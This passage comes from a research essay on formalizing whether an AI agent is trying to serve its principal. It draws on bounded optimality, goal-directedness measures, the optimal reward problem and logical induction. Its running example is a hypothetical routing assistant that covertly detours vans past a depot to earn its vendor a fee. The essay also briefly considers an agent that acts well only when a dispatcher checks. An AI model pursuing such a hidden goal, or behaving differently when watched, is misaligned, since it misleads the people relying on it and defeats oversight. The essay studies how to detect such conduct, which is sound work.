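Cognitive scientists have adapted bounded optimality to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define a resource-rational mind as the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime, among all the minds that a given brain could support. For a single decision, they look for the heuristic *h* that maximizes

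E[*u*(result)] − E[cost of running *h*],

where the cost is the value of whatever else the brain could have done with the same time and resources. This resembles Good's standard, but the person does not have to solve the problem on the spot. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found good heuristics for most decisions.

This approach gives satisficing a justification it lacked. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources. The approach can also show that an agent thinks too much. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen compared people with the best stopping rule for simple perceptual judgments and found that people gathered too much evidence before deciding, whereas research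 on judgment has often concluded that people decide too quickly.

Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for modeling the mind, not as a new norm for judging people. If a model predicts behavior badly, the researcher may revise its assumptions about the brain's limits and test the model again. This makes sense when the aim is to discover those limits. In a test of whether an assistant is trying, such revisions would let the vendor explain away any detour by proposing a new limit on what the assistant could search. Whoever runs the test should therefore fix the machine and the budget before looking at the routes.

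*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that alignment researchers have also taken up resource rationality because the humans whom an AI should serve have limited cognitive abilities. A definition of trying applies the same idea to the AI agent instead of its human principals.

### Why strict bounded optimality would fail nearly everyone

Somebody has to choose the environments in which a program should do well, and that choice can change which program counts as best. Suppose the sorter has either 3 seconds or 8 for each letter, and cannot tell which until time runs out. If 60% of letters allow 8 seconds, the slow rule alone is best, with a value of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If only 40% do, the slow rule is worth 0.28, and running the fast rule followed by the medium one is better, at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. In the first case, the bounded-optimal sorter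 fails on every 3-second letter, so someone who saw only those letters might conclude that it wasn't trying.

Das considers this choice of environments one of the two main open questions about bounded optimality. He proposes judging agents on the problems they would likely face if people deployed them in the real world. He also points out that a general-purpose agent must divide its resources among many tasks, so the best program overall may not be the best for any one of them. A language model that routes vans, drafts letters and writes code could be bounded-optimal across all its work and still route vans worse than a specialized program of the same size.

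Das also asks how anyone could find the best program. Bounded optimality doesn't require the agent to do an impossible calculation, but the designer's problem is itself intractable in most cases. Das gives the example of an agent called Mary, who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns the right answer after each one. Even if her computing resources are specified exactly, nobody can say which learning algorithm would earn her the most.

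Nobody has shown that any deployed AI system is bounded-optimal for the range of tasks it performs. If trying required bounded optimality, we would have no grounds for saying that any of these systems tries, and an honest assistant with a mediocre search method would fail the standard along with one that serves the vendor. Das suggests using the best *known* program as the benchmark instead. This is more practical, but it makes an agent's standing depend on other people's discoveries. If someone published a better routing algorithm, the assistant would fall short of the benchmark without having changed.

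### Grading an agent by what is within its reach

A definition can measure how far an agent falls short of the optimum instead of requiring the agent to reach it. Russell and Subramanian prove such a result for sorters that learn their rules from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε_q of the true value, the resulting program's value is at most ε + 2ε_q below that of the bounded-optimal program. The quality error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence of rules and underrate a better one. With ε = 0.03 and ε_q = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.05, even though nobody has identified the best program.

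*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by comparing it with an optimal one. The definition has two parameters, a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth *n*. For goals up to depth *n*, δ limits how far the agent's chance of success may fall below the optimal agent's. The definition requires nothing for deeper goals. It is a useful measure of ability, but the optimal agent has no computational limits, so a large δ could result from limited computing power as easily as from a lack of effort.

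A measure of trying needs a reference point that the agent could actually reach. One simple score is

(V(*l*) − V₀) / (V_ref − V₀),

where V₀ is the value of some crude baseline and V_ref is the value of the reference program. Suppose that visiting the courier firm's addresses in the order listed takes 180 minutes, and that the best known program finds route A, at 112. Route C, at 125 minutes, then scores 55/68, or 81%. Counting the firm's 480 minutes of fixed work would not change the score, because it cancels out. The choice of baseline does matter, since a baseline of 130 minutes would reduce the score for route C to 28%.

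Suppose another assistant searches honestly with a cruder method, and the best route it can find in thirty seconds takes 130 minutes. It scores 74% when measured from the 180-minute baseline against the best known program, below the 81% scored by the assistant that favors the depot. If each assistant is instead measured against the best it could have done with its own methods, the cruder one scores 100%, while the other stays at 81% because it could have found route A. The best known program is therefore a better reference for measuring competence, but whether an agent tries is better measured against its own ability.

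*$R^3$-Bench* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for language models. It gives a model several problems and one budget to share among them. Separate runs on each problem show how the model performs with different amounts of computation. The researchers use these runs to estimate how well the model would have done with an equal split of the budget, and with an allocation chosen by an oracle that knows how the model's performance on each problem responds to more computation. Comparing the model's actual performance with these estimates separates its ability to solve the problems from its ability to manage the budget.

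Five of the six leading models tested did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only one exceeded 50% on a measure of how often changes in strategy responded to new evidence and the remaining budget. The oracle is a hard standard to meet because a model has to guess which problems will benefit from more work while still working on them. An equal split of the budget doesn't require that foresight, so doing worse than an equal split would be harder to excuse.

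Even a low score against an agent's own ability does not prove that it has another goal. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can learn exactly the right values and still fail to choose the actions that serve them. The assistant that returned route C might have a faulty rule for deciding where to search. To find out whether it was serving the vendor, the firm would have to examine what determined where the assistant searched, as well as how much time the route lost.

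## Deciding whether the program has goals of its own

A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to represent the utility function used to evaluate it, so the best program for a machine may contain no goal and make no plans. Suppose the courier firm serves a few hundred regular combinations of addresses, and traffic hardly varies. The vendor could work out the best route for each combination in advance and supply a table of those routes. If the table fits in memory, it may beat any program that searches, because it returns the same routes without the delay.

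The firm may not care whether the table "intends" to save it time, as long as every morning's list is in the table. The difference matters when circumstances change, as Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* shows with two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The program that searches still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah argues that when we say an agent is pursuing a goal, we are predicting what it will do in new circumstances. Saying that the firm's program intends to save time is therefore a prediction about mornings outside the range used to evaluate it, which calling it bounded-optimal is not.

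A commenter replied that somebody must have had a goal in making the table. Shah agreed, but said that this goal need not be inside the system. If the vendor had filled the courier's table with depot routes, the intention to earn the fee would be the vendor's. Several formal definitions of goals and intentions apply to cases like this, but they do not all classify the table the same way.

### Goals as useful predictions

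The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics, work from its design, or take the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Dennett as saying that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. If P(*b* | U) is the probability of behavior *b* when the system is assumed to pursue goal U, the best goal to ascribe is the U that maximizes P(*b* | U), provided it predicts better than assuming no goal.

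A dispatcher who cannot read the assistant's code can still predict most of its routes by asking which would be quick. This method works equally well for a table of quick routes, so on Dennett's view the table also has the goal of saving time, at least for the lists it covers. If the assistant keeps sending vans on detours past the depot, the dispatcher can predict its routes better by assuming it wants the vendor to earn the fee. On mornings when the quickest route passes the depot, both goals predict the same route, so the intentional stance gives no reason to prefer either.

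### What the agent would have done otherwise

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined intention in 2018 by asking whether the agent would still have had reason to act as it did if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. In a simplified form, an agent that takes action *a* intends to affect a variable X if there is an alternative action *a*′ for which

E[U | *a*′, with X fixed at *x*ₐ] ≥ E[U | *a*],

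where *x*ₐ is the value X would take under *a*. Both U and the expectation are the agent's own. The full definition allows X to belong to a minimal set of variables that are fixed together, since an agent may have several reasons for one action. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop the idea for trained agents, including language models.

Suppose the assistant loses one unit of utility for each minute on the road and gains 20 if the vendor earns its fee. Route C takes 125 minutes and earns the fee, so it is worth −105. Route A takes 112 minutes and is worth −112, so the assistant returns C. If the vendor were going to receive the fee whichever route was chosen, A would be worth −92 and the assistant would return A instead. The assistant therefore intended the vendor to earn the fee. Suppose another assistant cares only about time and wrongly expects C to take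 110 minutes. Guaranteeing the fee would not make A more attractive to this assistant, so the fee is only a side effect of its choice.

To apply the definition, the firm needs the agent's utility function and beliefs, which are what it is trying to discover. But it can test the counterfactual by offering the vendor a flat fee whichever route the van takes, entering this in the assistant's data, and seeing whether the detours stop. A fixed table would go on returning depot routes, so the experiment would reveal no intention in the table. The firm would then have to apply the test to the vendor, by asking whether the vendor would have supplied a different table under a flat fee.

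### Comparing a policy with chance

Vanessa Kosoy's measure asks how rarely a policy chosen at random would serve a goal as well as the agent does. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which develops a theory of agents as part of the physical world, defines the score as

*g* = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G)], with π drawn from ξ,

where L is the expected loss, G is the agent's policy, and ξ is a baseline mixture of policies. With logarithms to base 2, a score of *g* bits means that one random policy in 2^*g* does at least as well.

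For the courier firm, the baseline is a random order of the twenty addresses. Suppose one order in ten passes the depot, one in a hundred million takes 130 minutes or less, and one in a billion takes 125 minutes or less. Route C is the quickest route that passes the depot. The honest assistant with the cruder search returns a 130-minute route that avoids the depot.

| Assistant | Score for "fewest minutes" | Score for "pass the depot, then fewest minutes" |
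|---|---|---|
| Returns route C | 30 bits | 61 bits |
| Honest but crude | 27 bits | 3 bits |

The assistant that favors the depot ranks above the honest one in the first column, as it did in the comparison with the best known program. Comparing each assistant's two scores with each other shows that the depot goal explains route C far better than speed does.

This comparison works only if the goals the firm may consider are restricted in some way. In *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023), Kosoy notes that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that policy. The honest assistant would score 61 bits for the goal of returning its own route. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued from constructions like this that behavior alone cannot reveal an agent's goals, but Kosoy disagrees.

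She subtracts the complexity of the goal from the score. Specifying one particular order of twenty addresses takes about 61 bits, which cancels the score for the contrived goal, whereas "pass the depot" takes only a few. One version of her measure also counts computation as part of complexity. Under that version, an agent scores highly when the complexity of matching its performance is much greater than the complexity of its goal. A table of good routes can still score as highly as a program that searches for them, because both implement the same policy.

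### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a measure that allows for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility that an agent could attain, they find the most random policy that attains it. This is the *maximum-entropy* policy, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single choice in situation *s*, these policies have the form

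π_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × EU(*a* | *s*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*a*′ | *s*)), summed over all actions *a*′.

When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting β compared with random guessing among *n* actions:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

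In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

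The same numbers apply to an assistant that chooses each morning between a direct route and a route via the depot, if each route is quicker on half of all mornings and by the same margin. An assistant that picks the quicker route 80% of the time, whichever route that is, scores 0.19 for speed and 0 for visiting the depot. One that always goes via the depot scores 0 for speed and 0.69 for visiting the depot.

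An assistant that always picked the *slower* route would score 0.69 for speed, because β can be negative, which lets the goal perfectly predict behavior that works against it. The firm would need the optional fix that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, which makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

They also prove that if the route affects the fee only through visits to the depot, an assistant's score for depot visits must be at least as high as its score for the fee. A firm with no access to the vendor's accounts could therefore look for the fee's influence in the vans' movements.

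The firm cannot use MEG to find out why an assistant falls short. The logarithm of π_β is β times expected utility, minus a term that does not depend on the action. For single choices over the same mornings, the score therefore depends only on the policy's average utility. If one assistant loses five minutes a day because its search runs out of time, and another loses the same amount on detours to the depot, they get the same score for speed, and only a score for some other goal can distinguish them.

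Easy tasks provide little evidence about goals. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues put an agent in a 4-by-10 grid and enlarged its target from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's score for the stated goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it by luck. Likewise, if many routes tie for the quickest, an assistant that returns one of them shows little about what it is trying to do.

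Xu and Rivera (2024) use a related comparison in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They choose two ways of sampling policies, one more goal-directed than the other, and divide the policy's probability under the more goal-directed method by its probability under the other.

### The optimal reward problem

All of these measures compare an agent's behavior with a candidate goal. If we also required the agent's own goal to be the same as H's before saying that it is trying to do what H wants, we would exclude some of the most useful limited agents, as work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Sorg shows.

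In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Designers usually use one reward function both to guide the agent and to evaluate it. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates the two. The designer's reward R_O measures how well the agent has served the designer, and an internal reward R guides the agent's planning and learning. The designer's task is to find

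R\* = argmax E[U_O(*h*) | *h* ~ M⟨G(R)⟩], over all R in a chosen set,

where M⟨G(R)⟩ is the history that results when agent G, guided by R, acts in environment M, and U_O(*h*) is the total or average of R_O over that history. If the set includes R_O, the best internal reward does at least as well as R_O by definition. Sorg points out that it can do no better if the agent has no limits, because an unlimited agent guided by R_O already acts optimally. The benefit comes from making up for the agent's limitations.

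In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can plan any number of steps ahead, but it cannot see the worm until reaching it, and its model of the world does not record where it has already looked. Sorg compared four agents over 200,000 steps, averaging the results of 200 trials.

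| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the designer's reward (eating worms) | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Guided by the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The agent with exactly the designer's goal did far worse than one acting at random. Its faulty model kept predicting that a worm might be in a place the agent had just searched, so the agent tended to get stuck there. The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not taken recently. This reward mostly favored novelty, which kept the agent moving between the corridors.

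Limited planning has a similar effect. In another experiment the worm was visible, but the agent could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Rewarding novelty helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At eight steps the agent could always plan as far as the worm, and the advantage disappeared.

The best internal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg built a world in which the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. The agent can eat worms where it finds them, but to catch a fish it must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. An agent with a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit, so the best internal reward gives worms a high value and penalizes fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the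 best internal reward instead rewards fish and penalizes worms.

### What "trying" requires if goals can differ

An agent can therefore serve its principal well without sharing the principal's goal, or share the goal and be nearly useless. The agent that ate two worms is easy to classify under Christiano's definition, which concerns motive, not ability. The agent that ate 14,900 is harder to classify, because a test that compared utility functions would reject it.

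The courier firm could face the same question. Suppose it discovers that the assistant's internal score includes a bonus for passing the depot. The vendor says the bonus steers a crude search toward good routes because the depot is next to the ring road. This could be true, and the firm can check by removing the bonus and running the assistant on the same mornings with the same thirty-second limit. The bonus was helping the firm if the routes get slower without it, but not if the average falls from 125 minutes to 112.

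The result would hold only for that budget. In Sorg's fishing world, an agent with the best internal reward for a 25,000-step life would keep eating worms if it lived for 50,000 steps, long after fishing would have become worthwhile. Similarly, a bonus that helps a slow search may lengthen the routes once the vendor installs a faster computer.

It also matters who adjusts the internal goal. In these experiments, Sorg chose it by searching over many candidates, and the agent could not change it. The novelty-seeking agent served the designer, but it would have kept seeking novelty even if doing so had stopped producing worms. It therefore fails the working schema, which requires an agent to choose its computations and actions based on how well they would serve H. Sorg also describes an algorithm that adjusts the internal reward while the agent runs, in whatever direction increases the designer's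 reward. An agent that runs this algorithm is more plausibly trying, because the designer's reward determines which goals it keeps.

A definition of trying can therefore allow an agent to have its own goals, provided the agent would change them if they stopped serving H. To count a program with fixed internal goals, or a table, as trying, we would have to apply the definition to the designer and the program together.

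### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its main objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. The courier's assistant could be aiming for quick routes, for routes quick enough that the firm renews its contract, or for quick routes on days when the dispatcher is checking. When these goals lead to the same behavior, no score based on that behavior can distinguish them.

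They also object that the causal models behind MEG describe a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the causal diagram contains a loop. Game theory can handle such loops, but this requires further assumptions about the agents and computation that grows exponentially. Routing assistants at rival firms would raise this problem if each tried to avoid the roads the other's vans were about to fill.

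Some of their other examples are less convincing. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, so random movement is as good as any plan. They say the verdict depends on how we set up the model. But if the mouse's choice makes no difference to the outcome, MEG is zero for every policy, which is the right answer because no behavior could be evidence of the goal.

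Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behavior emerges in realistic simulations of several agents, but they accept such measures as practical tools if researchers use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions prominently.

MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. They note that if the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goals, and warn that a low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variables.

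Stating a measure makes the interpretation explicit, so other people can check it. Before collecting any routes, the firm and the vendor could agree on a list of candidate goals, the variables to record and the mornings to include. Both would then get the same scores from the same data, and any remaining dispute would be about the list. The vendor has an interest in keeping its fee off that list. If the firm did not know about the fee, it would not think to add it, and the assistant would only seem rather poor at finding quick routes.

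## Setting the beliefs against which the agent is judged

Even if the firm and the vendor agree on a list of candidate goals, they cannot tell which goal a route served without knowing what the assistant believed about the roads. The working schema uses the assistant's own credences to judge it. If the assistant had unlimited computation, these would be ordinary probabilities. But a limited agent often has to act partway through a calculation, and standard probability theory has no way to represent what it believes at that point.

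### Why unfinished calculations break the laws of probability

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons we might be unsure what a computer will output when we know its program. We may not know the input, perhaps because it was determined by a coin toss we did not see. Or we may not have worked out the result, for example when the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. Thinking longer can reduce this second kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, but it can't tell us how the coin landed.

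Probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, in the logician's sense that the first claim cannot be true while the second is false. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit. By the same argument, they must be certain of every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

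If the map and timetable settle which of two routes is shorter, an assistant that assigns probability 0.8 to "route A is shorter" violates the laws of probability, which require 1 if route A is shorter and 0 if it isn't. Every mathematician who thought a theorem was very likely, but not certain, before anyone had proved it violated them in the same way.

The usual defense of these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money in every possible state of the world. Suppose the assistant pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is shorter, when the map implies that B is. The ticket is worthless in every state of the world that fits the map. But the bookmaker only had to finish the calculation first, so the loss shows that the assistant had less time to calculate, not that it reasoned badly with the time it had. Garber calls the standard view absurd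 on its face in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He thinks it is no more irrational to be ignorant of the smallest prime above a million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

### Loosening the laws

I. J. Good, who also proposed type II rationality, recognized the problem by 1950 and suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for estimates that a reasoner makes under a time limit. These estimates can change through thinking alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, explains that such estimates cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability because satisfying those laws itself takes computation.

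In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner should have to obey the laws of probability only as far as its logical knowledge goes. The assistant could then keep its credence of 0.8 until it worked out that B is shorter, at which point it would have to lower the credence to 0.

Garber wanted to explain how such discoveries should change a reasoner's other beliefs. His main example is Einstein, who in 1915 supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen the connection as soon as he formulated the theory, so it could not have raised his confidence later. Garber's answer is that the real Einstein had to learn that the theory implied the old observation.

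To represent this, Garber treats "the theory implies the observation" as a single unit with no internal structure, in a small language built for the problem at hand. The reasoner can then give it any credence between 0 and 1 and update on it as usual. In his numerical example, a scientist gives credence 0.4 to a theory, 0.4 to the claim that it implies a known observation, and 0.3 to both together. When the scientist discovers the implication, their credence in the theory rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Garber also requires that anyone certain of one claim, and certain that it implies a second, be certain of the second. He proves that this requirement still allows logical uncertainty.

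The assistant could treat "route A is shorter" the same way. However, these repairs permit a credence of 0.8 without giving any reason to prefer it to 0.3. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to approaches like Hacking's, and it also applies to Garber's. An assistant could assign 0.99 to "the depot route is shorter" every morning without calculating anything and still satisfy Garber's constraints.

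### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which a reasoner passes if no one with limited computation could keep making money from its credences. Their shortest statement of the definitions is in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every claim in some formal language. A price of 0.8 means it will buy or sell, for 80 cents, a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover, adds statements to a list of what it has proved. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for claims before the deductive process proves or disproves them.

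A *trader* is a strategy that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. It must run in polynomial time, so its computing time on day *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*. A trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of assigning true and false to the claims that is consistent with what the prover has established so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit over time. The lower limit excludes traders that double their stake after every loss. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

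Suppose a reasoner always prices the claim "today's depot route is the shorter one" at 80 cents. The claim is true on half of all mornings, and the prover settles it by evening. A trader who sells one share a day receives 80 cents and pays out 50 on average, for a profit of about $300 over a thousand days. By starting small and increasing the bets only with money already won, the trader could make this profit grow forever at limited risk. A logical inductor would therefore have to lower its price toward 50 cents, or learn to predict on which mornings the claim is true.

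Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. They also derived many properties from the single criterion:

- The price of each claim settles down. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.
- The settled prices obey the laws of probability, and reach 0 or 1 only for claims that the prover can disprove or prove.
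- Prices reflect patterns long before the proofs arrive. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety* that an AI agent could use logical induction to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it, while the agent is still looking for a proof.

A courier firm could not run this algorithm in thirty seconds. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm uses computation inefficiently and its good properties appear only in the limit, or after a time for which they have only poor bounds. *ARCHES* similarly argues that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

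### From credences to choices

Logical induction is a theory of belief, but the assistant also has to choose a route. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain that taking the action with the highest expected utility at the logical inductor's prices fails because it is difficult to make claims about actions the agent does not take. If the assistant is convinced that the coast road is terrible, it will never send a van there, so it will never find out if it is wrong. Occasional random choices would fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that rationality should require an agent to randomize.

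They also give an example in which a logically omniscient agent cannot choose consistently. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows which option it will choose, so it also knows that the other one pays more. It would then choose the other one, which contradicts what it knew.

Their alternative is a theory of choice without credences. An agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each an efficiently computable rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions.

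The first is that it must not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate must be no higher than its average reward. The second concerns any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get. The agent may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if it has a reason, so it must follow the hypothesis's recommendations again and again, without end, and find that the promises fail. In symbols, the hypothesis's record over these tests,

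Σ (*r* − promised reward),

must fall toward minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

An agent that meets all the conditions makes sensible choices about facts it has not computed. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if a very remote binary digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. Standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. Here, though, one hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often and must eventually estimate at least 0.6. Since it must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits, the bets earn only 0.5 on average, so it must take the certain payment almost every time.

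Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner keeps the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small, shrinking allowance. In one of their examples, the allowance is 1/(*n* × *i*²) for the hypothesis at place *i* on the list in round *n*.

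In an auction with only two hypotheses, suppose both get the allowance before bidding. The first recommends the ring road and promises a reward of 0.7, which it always delivers. The second recommends the depot road and promises 0.9, but delivers 0.6. The depot hypothesis first has enough saved to outbid its rival on the ninth morning. It then loses at least 0.1 each time it wins, and has to save up again. It wins 12 times in the first thousand mornings and 29 times in the first million. The assistant therefore never stops testing the depot road, but the tests soon become so rare that the firm loses very little from them.

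The agent in this construction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such agent can avoid this except in trivial cases. They contrast their approach with bounded optimality, which moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who must find the best program for a machine. A designer can build a boundedly rational inductive agent without finding that program, but the agent is guaranteed to behave reasonably only in the limit. The theory also takes the rewards as given, so an assistant rewarded with the vendor's fee could meet both conditions while learning to serve the vendor.

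### Alignment relative to the agent's credences

Neither theory supplies credences that an assistant with only thirty seconds to compute could be required to hold, so a workable definition has to start from the credences it does hold. Let P_*n* be the agent's credences after *n* seconds of computation, which may be incoherent, and let EU_*n*(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a* for H, calculated from P_*n*.

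Relative to P_*n*, the agent's choice is aligned with H if it chooses among the options it has found according to EU_*n*.

Suppose the assistant has narrowed its search to two routes when its thirty seconds run out. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to "route A is shorter". If this is true, A is 10 minutes faster than B, and if it is false, A is 15 minutes slower. A is therefore expected to be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 minutes faster, so the assistant returns A. Another ten seconds of calculation would have shown that B is shorter. The van takes 15 minutes longer than it would have on B, but the assistant's choice was aligned relative to P₃₀.

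A second assistant has a credence of only 0.2 in the same claim and returns A anyway. By its own credences, the expected result is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15, a loss of 10 minutes. Its van loses the same 15 minutes, but its choice was not aligned, and would not have been even if A had turned out to be shorter.

An agent that is aligned in this sense can still be unsafe. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a friendly goal, but its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

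### When the description changes the answer

EU_*n* has a single value only if the credences are consistent. Suppose the assistant gives 0.8 to "route A is shorter" and 0.5 to "route B is shorter", because it worked on the two questions separately and never noticed that both cannot be true. By the first credence, choosing A saves an expected 5 minutes. By the second, choosing A has a 0.5 chance of saving 10 minutes and a 0.5 chance of losing 15, an expected loss of 2.5 minutes. The choice of A is therefore aligned if judged by the first credence but misaligned if judged by the second.

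Eventual coherence does not prevent this. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could assign 100% probability to each of two incompatible claims about a program's output until it can run the program, and still be coherent in the limit. They therefore also want credences to be approximately coherent in the meantime. Logical inductors learn this kind of coherence for patterns that an efficient trader could spot, but again with no useful bound on how long it takes.

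The firm also cannot assume that incoherence is a failure to try. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that people often violate coherence because they are deliberating in the most rational way open to them, and could avoid it only by wasting effort. An assistant that spent its thirty seconds checking that all its credences agreed would have little time left to look for routes.

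A better solution is to use a small language, as Garber does. Before the trial, the firm and the vendor can agree on the claims that describe each choice, such as the number of minutes each route takes, and record the assistant's credences in those claims only. If its program shows which estimate determined the route, they can use that estimate. Otherwise, when two reasonable descriptions lead to opposite answers, the definition gives no answer for that morning.

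### Why one morning is not enough

Guarantees in the limit do not constrain any single decision. An agent could send every van past the depot for ten years, behave perfectly from then on, and still be a boundedly rational inductive agent, because no finite number of rounds affects either condition. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, saying that their agent must *learn* to bet evenly on remote binary digits of π but need not do so at the start.

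The right credence for a single uncomputed claim is also unclear. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, notes that the best output for a single question is the true answer. He therefore evaluates methods of assigning credences over a whole class of questions, and compares only methods that run within a set computing limit. The class also needs a probability distribution, because if we judged each method by its worst case, the best policy would be to answer 0.5 to everything, unless the method could solve the problem exactly.

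For the courier firm, the class is the mornings it expects to have. The firm can collect all the claims to which the assistant gave a credence of 0.8 and find out later how many were true. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared difference between the credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. If 80% of the claims were true, the assistant scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If only half were true, it scores 0.34, whereas giving each claim a credence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

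The score measures how accurate the assistant's credences about the roads are, but not whether the assistant acts on them. An assistant with a bad score may therefore be incompetent and still trying, while one with a good score can have accurate credences and ignore them.

### Questions the agent leaves unanswered

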